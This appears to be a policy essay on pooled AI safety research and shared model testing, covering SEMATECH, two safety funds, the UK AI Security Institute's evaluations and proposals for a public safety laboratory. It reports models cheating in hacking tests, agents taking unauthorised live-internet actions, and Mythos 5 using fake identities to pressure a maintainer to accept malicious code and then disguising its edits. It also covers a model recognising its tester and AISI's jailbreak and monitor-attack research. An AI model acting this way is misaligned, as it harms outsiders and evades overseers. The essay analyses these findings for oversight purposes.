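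*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) found serious problems in the original study. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of its results, even with data from Irwin and Klenow. One published estimate, a fall of about one percentage point, was a hundredth of a point when they reran it. Another, which gave more weight to large companies, stayed at about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their own estimates were still very imprecise.

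They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but they could not tell why. Companies that plan their research together may, for example, agree to do less of it if competitors would have gained little from it. The $300 million is therefore a rough estimate of reduced spending, and nobody knows how much of the reduction came from avoiding duplication.

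The members' own decisions are better evidence that they gained something. After public funding ended in 1996, they paid more than they had before. Intel believed that its payments of about $17 million a year had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production. American chip makers also regained their lead in the world market, but a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and growing demand for microprocessors helped them.

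Duplication can be useful even when it looks wasteful. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that companies with a common plan explore fewer possibilities and risk "collective myopia", especially when a technology is new. Moore gives a small example from SEMATECH, which helped coordinate a move to larger silicon wafers. Some suppliers complained that the move had started too early. They had invested in the new equipment before chip makers were willing to use it. Without a common plan, fewer suppliers might have made that mistake at the same time.

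SEMATECH's members pooled money, staff and research on equipment, but kept their chip designs, factories and most of their research to themselves. They needed some of this private research to use the joint results. An AI developer would likewise need its own safety researchers to adapt a shared method to its models and to notice if the method did not work.

### Two funds for AI safety research

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* puts the fund at more than $10 million and names four philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. SEMATECH spent $10 million about every 18 days, even without adjusting for inflation.

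The fund gives grants to independent researchers. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. So an organisation whose members are AI developers now runs a fund for researchers who may need to criticise those developers' models.

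The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, says the second-round projects were selected from more than 100 proposals. The fund will use its remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, is larger. Its other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute says the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The project also offers researchers computing power that many of them could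 not otherwise afford, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

The institute oversees project selection. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money will not affect the selection. It also reports that the first 60 projects span eight countries and that a second round was due to open in summer 2026.

Neither fund commits its backers to one method, whereas SEMATECH's members committed to a common plan for equipment. The AI Safety Fund is the narrower one. A call for proposals that closed in January 2025 covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Alignment Project supports work in fields from computer science to cognitive science, so its researchers can pursue competing ideas about how to make AI systems behave as intended.

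Even a varied set of projects can share a weakness, because the same people choose them all. Suppose a fund supports 20 projects, each with an independent 3% chance of finding a method that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 46%. But suppose the selectors choose only projects that rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an independent 6% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 35%. A fund could reduce this danger by letting several separate panels each choose some of the projects.

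The two funds pool money and project selection, while the companies keep their models, staff and safety research separate. The clearest gain so far is in testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports that the AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to help find out whether AI models could assist dangerous work with viruses. As with any common test, developers that relied on it alone would all miss the risks it doesn't cover. The Alignment Project's first grants are too recent to judge by their results.

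### Which research rivals can share

SEMATECH's members found it easier to cooperate on equipment than on their own manufacturing processes. AI safety research is harder to separate from commercial work, because the same discovery can make a model both safer and more useful. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it both to refuse harmful requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. A developer that shared an improvement to this method would help its competitors build a better product.

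*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) deals with a similar problem. It considers whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for safety work.

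Their paper is about states such as the US and China. Companies in the same country, by contrast, can sign contracts that a court will enforce, and they have less reason than states to fear that a rival will use shared research as a weapon. But they compete for the same customers, so they may guard a training method even if it has no military value. They also have to comply with antitrust law.

The table applies the three concerns, together with the fear of losing trade secrets, to research that AI developers might share.

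| Research | What sharing could give away | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to check that a test network is sealed | Very little | Publish it |
| Ways to verify claims about a training run | Details of the developer's computing systems | Publish the method and let an outsider hold the data |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hints for attackers, and answers that a developer could train on | Give the questions only to trusted testers |
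| Methods for studying a model's inner workings | The model's architecture | Develop them on models whose weights are already public |
| Training methods that improve behaviour | Ways to make a competing product better | Publish the principle and keep the exact recipe private |

The first two rows are closest to SEMATECH's equipment, since all developers need such tools and few customers would choose a model because of them. The last row may matter most for safety, but companies have the strongest reason to keep that work secret. A fund for outside researchers avoids part of this problem, because they have no product to protect. However, a method that works on the small public models they can afford to study may fail on a frontier model.

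### When safer methods lead to more risk

Sharing a good safety method could also backfire. In their work on safety-performance tradeoffs, Robert Trager and his co-authors argue that safer methods can lead developers to take more risk. Developers usually have to give something up for safety, such as time or some of their product's capability. A better method reduces that sacrifice, so a developer can either lower its risk or release a more powerful model sooner. Similarly, a driver with better brakes can stop sooner or drive faster.

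An invented example shows how this could happen. A company can release a cautious model, which earns $1 billion, or an ambitious one, which earns $2 billion. A disaster would cost the company $50 billion and everybody else $100 billion. The company considers only its own gains and losses. Without any new method, the chance of disaster is 0.5% for the cautious model and 4% for the ambitious one.

| Effect of the shared method | Company's expected gain, cautious model | Company's expected gain, ambitious model | Risk of the model it releases |
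|---|---|---|---|
| No method | $0.75 billion | $0 | 0.5% |
| Cuts every risk by half | $0.875 billion | $1 billion | 2% |
| Cuts every risk by 90% | $0.975 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.4% |

In the second row, the method works as promised, but the risk is four times as high as before because the company now prefers the ambitious model. In the third row, the company also chooses the ambitious model, but the method cuts risk enough to make up for it. With these numbers, a method that cuts risk by less than about 43% leaves the company cautious and makes everyone safer. A method that cuts risk by more than 87.5% also makes everyone safer, even though the company chooses the ambitious model. A method in between makes a disaster more likely.

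The middle range is wider when competition is strong. Suppose customers leave cautious models once rivals release ambitious ones, so the ambitious model earns $1.5 billion more instead of $1 billion. A method that cuts risk by only about 15% would then be enough to make the company switch to the ambitious model. Sharing a method makes this scenario more likely, because it gives every developer the same reason to be ambitious at the same time.

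The method still lowers the chance of disaster if something stops the company from taking the extra risk. If a rule allowed only the cautious model, a method that halves risk would cut the chance of disaster to 0.25%. Making the company pay for all $150 billion of damage would have the same effect, since it would then lose $1 billion on average by releasing the ambitious model. Developers could also agree in advance that a better method will not by itself justify a more dangerous release, though they would need a way to check that everyone kept the agreement.

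A higher risk can also be worth taking if the more powerful model brings large enough benefits. In the second row, the company's expected gain is $0.25 billion higher than with no method, while the expected loss to everybody else is $1.5 billion higher. The ambitious model would therefore have to be worth at least $1.25 billion more to its users, beyond what they pay for it. This calculation makes less sense for a disaster that money could not repair.

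The argument comes from models of how developers might behave, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The argument also applies more to some safety research than to other kinds. A better test for dangerous abilities may show that an AI system is riskier than its developer thought, which is a reason to be more cautious. A passing result could make the developer less cautious, particularly if the test is easy.

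The effect is most dangerous when the shared method has a hidden flaw. Suppose three developers adopt the method meant to halve risk, and each releases the ambitious model, but the method does nothing. Each developer then runs a 4% risk while believing it is 2%. If the disasters are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is 11.5%, compared with 1.5% if all three had stayed cautious without the method.

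## A government institute that tests several developers' models: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which oversees the Alignment Project, also tests frontier models itself. It is the closest thing to a public safety laboratory because the British government pays for it, it examines models from several competing developers, and it has no model of its own to sell.

### Public money and voluntary access

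The UK government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that one of the institute's aims is to ensure that progress in AI does not catch the UK and the world off guard. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers.

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, puts its budget at about £50 million a year, after £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it. If that is right, AISI's annual budget is about what METR raised in six months of 2026. AISI says its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024.

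AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault, and it does not ask for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to contribute expertise to industry standards, not to mandate requirements. Developers give it access voluntarily. AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and agreed in May 2026 to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards with Microsoft.

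Under these arrangements, developers let AISI test some models before release and switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. Competitors rarely get either kind of access. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some filters for each other in 2025, but only on models that were already public.

### Two companies' models on one simulated network

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to find out whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack, not just use the separate skills involved. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

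AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results from April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

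In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also succeeded three times out of ten. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and was the first model to solve a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per version are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence that the newer version had improved. If it had, a test of one version can be out of date before the developer releases the next.

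Because AISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same network, it could tell that the two competitors had reached a similar level within weeks of each other. A government preparing for attacks needs to know that, since restricting one company's model would leave the other available. Each company could have built a network like this for its own models, but the two networks would probably have differed in difficulty, so scores of three in ten on both would have been weak evidence that the models were equally capable.

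AISI also combines results from different companies' models to estimate how fast the field is advancing. For each model it estimates a time horizon, the length of hacking task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the longest horizon was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

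Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. They succeeded on nearly every attempt at the longest tasks in the set, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure their horizons precisely. A disadvantage of a shared test is that when it becomes too easy, it stops distinguishing between every developer's best models at about the same time.

The same methods work on models whose weights anyone can download, and AISI needs nobody's permission to test these. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So when a developer withholds a dangerous capability, less time now passes before an open-weight model has it.

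Some findings concern behaviour instead of skill. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. A developer that saw this only in its own model might blame a quirk of its training. When every company's models do it, a shared cause is more likely, such as training that rewards finishing the task by any means. The tests could also be the cause, since they all came from AISI.

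### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reached a less favourable result on GPT-6 Astra than its developer, OpenAI, had. When OpenAI released the model, it said that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary by the security company Socket, gives some of the figures: in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, monitors flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol.

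AISI tested for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra made such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Socket, the simulated targets were maintainers of open-source software.

OpenAI and AISI can both be right. Judging by the flagged cases, OpenAI mostly simulated office and software work, in which serious misbehaviour was very rare, whereas AISI looked for one dangerous kind of misbehaviour. A model can behave better than its predecessor across thousands of ordinary tasks and still be more likely to attack outsiders in the situation that AISI simulated. Which model is safer overall depends on how often people put the models in such situations.

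OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem on 9 September, before AISI published, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI's result illustrates that general warning. Its researchers had good reason to try this test, because two months earlier a model in one of their own experiments had attempted a supply-chain attack on real software.

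AISI also looks for ways around developers' safeguards. In February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests. Another AISI team attacks the monitors that companies use to watch their AI agents. When one technique defeats several companies' defences, each company learns that the weakness is not specific to its own system. But AISI can only report the weakness, and each developer decides whether and how to fix it.

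### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The supply-chain attempt took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, during a comparison of two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One of those runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
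|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

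Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity.

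Unlike Irregular's customers, AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet. It allowed this so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It did not tell the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

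AISI also made ordinary mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve unless the agent went beyond its task. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. Its security team noticed the problem through general monitoring, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

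AISI, Irregular and OpenAI all had serious incidents with AI agents within a few months of each other, though they are separate organisations with separate test systems. Open internet access contributed to the incidents at AISI and Irregular. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks with no valid solution, and some of AISI's agents wrongly concluded that theirs couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI says it had been common practice to give agents internet access and disable filters in such tests. Evaluators who share a practice can fail in the same way even if they share no software, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

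AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests afterwards. It tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during each run and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its work around 1 October. During the pause, AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. But a pause at a shared laboratory can delay tests of every developer's models, whereas a developer's own safety problem usually interrupts only that developer's tests.

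The developers whose models AISI tests may now also influence how it works. In August, while preparing to release Astra, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside organisations that run its riskier tests. This is sensible because OpenAI knows what its model can do, but if every tester adopts one developer's recommendations, they will all share any gaps in those recommendations.

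### Faults in shared tests

AISI gives away much of its software. In 2024 it released Inspect, a program for running tests on language models, and it later released a collection of ready-made tests, as well as tools for isolating AI agents. Other evaluators use Inspect, which saves them work and makes their results easier to compare.

A mistake in Inspect could also affect many results at once. In the institutes' 2024 pilot, the three programs' differing results exposed the error in Singapore's mathematics score. If all three institutes had used the same faulty program, the error might have gone unnoticed. One advantage of Inspect over private software is that anyone can read its code and report a fault. This helps more with programming errors than with tests that measure the wrong thing, because the code for such a test can work perfectly.

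Outside help did not prevent a fault in AISI's hardest test. After April, AISI built a more secure simulated network, Zero Energy, without planting a route for attackers to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. A badly configured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they started from a better position than AISI had intended.

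OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If all three models faced the same configuration, the router cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. However, the router and the absence of human defenders make the result weaker evidence about real networks.

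The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to build and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* quotes AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, saying he had expected this series of tests to last much longer. AISI plans to try other companies' models next. If they all succeed too, Zero Energy will no longer show which is the most dangerous.

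Developers could also prepare their models for a test they know. AISI has published a paper describing its earlier simulated networks, so a company could build similar ones and train on them, even without intending to cheat. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all situations, and AISI's tests cover two fifths of the situations where it misbehaves. If the developer removes only the misbehaviour that the tests cover, the model will score 0% on the tests and still misbehave in 12% of all situations. The danger is greater when every developer prepares for the same tester, because then nobody has a reason to look for the misbehaviour its tests miss. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this with AISI's tests, and keeping some tests secret would make it harder.

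A model may recognise the tester without any help from its developer. In April 2026, AISI reported placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of a timeline of AISI's research. If a model behaved better whenever it recognised AISI, the institute would misjudge it, and could misjudge other companies' models in the same way. Having several testers with different systems would make such mistakes easier to discover.

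### American models and American permission

The most capable models AISI tests come from American companies, which gives the US government a say in what it can test. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard reported that a British official confirmed the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably still use the public versions, but only with the filters on.

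Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI earlier that month, explaining that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models. That was true at least for OpenAI, which says the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI had in the Zero Energy test predated the model's November release.

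The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It and AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released in late 2024. In July 2026, the two bodies published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. By October, AISI's list of technical partners included a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which may be CAISI under a new name.

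CAISI cannot license models or forbid their release, and the federal review of new models that the US government ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. Formally, American testers depend on developers' consent as much as AISI does. But the September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, and a senior official called it the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard also reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that could face such an order has a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. AISI has more money than CAISI, but the UK government puts no comparable pressure on developers.

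Two national testers could check each other's work, which would help if one made a mistake like AISI's with the faulty prompt or the router. A joint assessment, as with Kimi K3, saves effort but produces only one answer. Separate tests followed by a comparison would show where the two bodies disagree. Both would need access to the same model, and the American request at least delays AISI's access.

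Developers that work with AISI have pooled testing staff, simulated networks and software, but have kept their models, training and release decisions to themselves. AISI has compared competing models on equal terms and found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's headline results did not show, although it is hard to say how much safer this made any released model. AISI's decisions about internet access exposed real people to agents from two companies during its July runs. No developer is known to have released a dangerous model because AISI's tests missed something, but a blind spot in those tests could affect all of them.

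## Proposals for a public safety laboratory serving several developers

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and since September the White House has tried to delay AISI's access to the newest American models. AISI's budget is about £66 million a year according to Mint's *AI oversight*, or £50 million according to the unofficial estimate. Several researchers and legislators want a public laboratory with more money, a legal right to examine models, or both. Some would make it international, while others would put it in the US Department of Energy. No government has created such a laboratory yet.

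### A laboratory like CERN

Many of the international proposals take CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. European governments founded it in 1954 to help rebuild science after the Second World War, and 23 member states now pay for it, according to Chatham House.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose an institution of this kind, called the "AI Safety Project". It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them a large supply of computing power to study how to make advanced AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues argue that companies may spend too little on such research because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they pay.

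The US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have to start the project, because other countries take the risks less seriously. More countries could join later. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. Ho and colleagues assign standards and inspections to a separate organisation, so the project would have no power over developers.

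Ho and colleagues have two main doubts about the project. Developers may refuse to share their models, and the project might hire safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how models are built and correct mistakes early. Researchers could hold posts at both places, which would reduce the second problem. Ho and colleagues do not claim that the project would be the best way to make AI safer.

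Other plans with the CERN label have different aims. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would study how to make AI trustworthy, but would also build advanced models, develop applications and work on hardware. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years, which is more than a hundred times AISI's budget per year. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners. A board of member countries would control the institution, and two independent expert boards would advise it.

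An institution that trains its own frontier models is a frontier developer, even if governments own it. It could do valuable safety research and share the results, but it would also be one more place where a dangerous model could escape or be stolen. Other developers might hesitate to show their unreleased models to a competitor. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and describes a project whose member countries would ban all other frontier training. Forethought explicitly distinguishes this from a safety-only research effort.

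The blog post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments are most likely to build a CERN for AI as a new European developer, and that this version would help safety least. A reply below the post, which its author says was written with Claude, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". The post's author thinks AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and would prefer a treaty limiting AI development, with an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that countries comply.

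The post is right that research alone gives a reckless company no reason to change. But inspectors would need reliable tests to tell whether a model had crossed a limit, and a safety laboratory could develop them. The two institutions could therefore work together, but if governments have time and political support for only one, it matters which comes first.

The comparison with CERN also has a weakness. CERN built the machines it needed and its physicists had no commercial product to protect, whereas a safety laboratory would have to study models that belong to competing companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports a CERN for AI but says the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier also favours an international research body and stresses the unusual historical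 conditions that produced CERN.

### The Energy Department bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

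The department could demand a model's code, weights, training data and architectural details. Its staff would look for signs that the model might escape human control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons. They would attack the model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those they expect real attackers to use. The programme would give each developer a formal report on the risks and, where feasible, arrange independent assessments.

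Developers that did not take part could not release their models, and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

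Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money, and calls the programme a de facto regulatory scheme because developers would face penalties for withholding information. Without extra funds, the department would have to take staff and computing power from other work, so it might run only a few thorough tests even with a strong legal right to examine models.

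The threshold could also let dangerous models through. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of this fall comes from training methods that need fewer operations, so later models could match the abilities of earlier models above the threshold while staying below 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

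A narrower bill followed in 2026. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes the ATOMIC Act, which would have the department's national laboratories test whether models could reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around safeguards or behave unpredictably in high-stakes settings. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets.

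This suits the national laboratories, because few people outside them can judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is both correct and dangerous. But the spending threshold would exclude a small company that built a capable model cheaply.

The table compares the four designs.

| | AI Safety Project | Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | Risk Evaluation Act | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
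| Main work | Safety research | Safety research, new models, applications and hardware | Testing and advice to Congress | Testing for nuclear risks |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | Builds its own | Compulsory, including weights on request | Compulsory secure access |
| Computing power | Large, no amount given | Enough to build frontier models | None set aside | Presumably the national laboratories' own |
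| Money | Shared contributions, no total | €30–35 billion over three years | None authorised | Not reported |
| Control | Governments, companies and civil society | Board of member countries | Secretary of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Status | Research proposal | Think-tank blueprint | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Introduced in the House in 2026 |

Congress could instead expand CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI. Mint puts CAISI's budget at only $10 million a year. In June 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported on a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for three years and make CAISI permanent in law. The draft would also have the Department of Energy and two other agencies set up a testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together.

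In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). However, MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan would combine continuous testing by government and independent experts with audits before release.

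### Testing, research and access to models

A laboratory needs researchers as well as testers, although one that only ran tests could concentrate on giving developers prompt, comparable results. Tests become less useful once models can pass them, as AISI found when models succeeded the first time it used its hardest simulated network. Researchers can design new tests and work out why a model failed. Doing research also makes it easier for a laboratory to recruit scientists who could earn more at a company.

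The laboratory could develop some tests with outside companies, as CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI) has done. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, which came out of the agency's research partnership with Scale AI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they answered most questions even when they identified the possible danger. It kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

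Such a partnership could save the laboratory time. But the incidents at Irregular show why the laboratory should check the company's work itself, and why one outside company's test should not be the only check on every developer.

The access a laboratory needs also depends on the work. Ho and colleagues say that staff can search for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in safeguards through an API, without the weights. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights and architecture, but an older, less sensitive model may be good enough. A laboratory could therefore keep older models on its own computers and send staff to developers to examine the newest ones.

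If the laboratory held copies of the newest models, it could test them with secret questions without sending those questions through the developers' servers, and it could be sure that a model did not change during a test. But each copy gives thieves another target, and a laboratory with every developer's weights would be an especially valuable one.

Suppose each of three developers has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If a laboratory with the same risk holds copies from all three, the chance that a particular developer's weights are stolen rises from 5% to 9.75%. The chance that all three sets are stolen rises from about one in 8,000 to about one in 20.

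A government laboratory might be more secure than this. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) said that no company had then reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. But even a perfectly secure laboratory would not protect the copies that developers kept. Visits avoid the extra copy, so the laboratory should hold the latest weights only when a test cannot be done any other way.

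### Advice or the power to block

The ban in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies only to developers that refuse to cooperate. A developer that handed over everything the department asked for could release a model that had failed every test. The department would report the danger but would have to rely on others to act on it.

Belfield describes how a government could go further by first requiring developers to report large training runs, then to submit evidence that each run was acceptably safe, and eventually, perhaps, to get permission. A regulator could also use independent tests to decide whether a developer may release a model. If the evidence was too weak, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

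Some proposals from 2026 separate the examiner from the authority that can stop a company:

- The Frontier Act would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
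- Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the danger would have to involve more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage.
- Australia's government plans a regulator that can impose penalties, with technical expertise from the country's AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there was no draft law when the government announced the plan in November.

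If the laboratory's own staff could stop a launch, developers would have more reason to hide problems from them and dispute every finding, and the laboratory would face more political pressure over each result. Nuclear power has a similar separation between advice and enforcement, in which INPO can speak frankly to plant managers and the NRC can close the plant.

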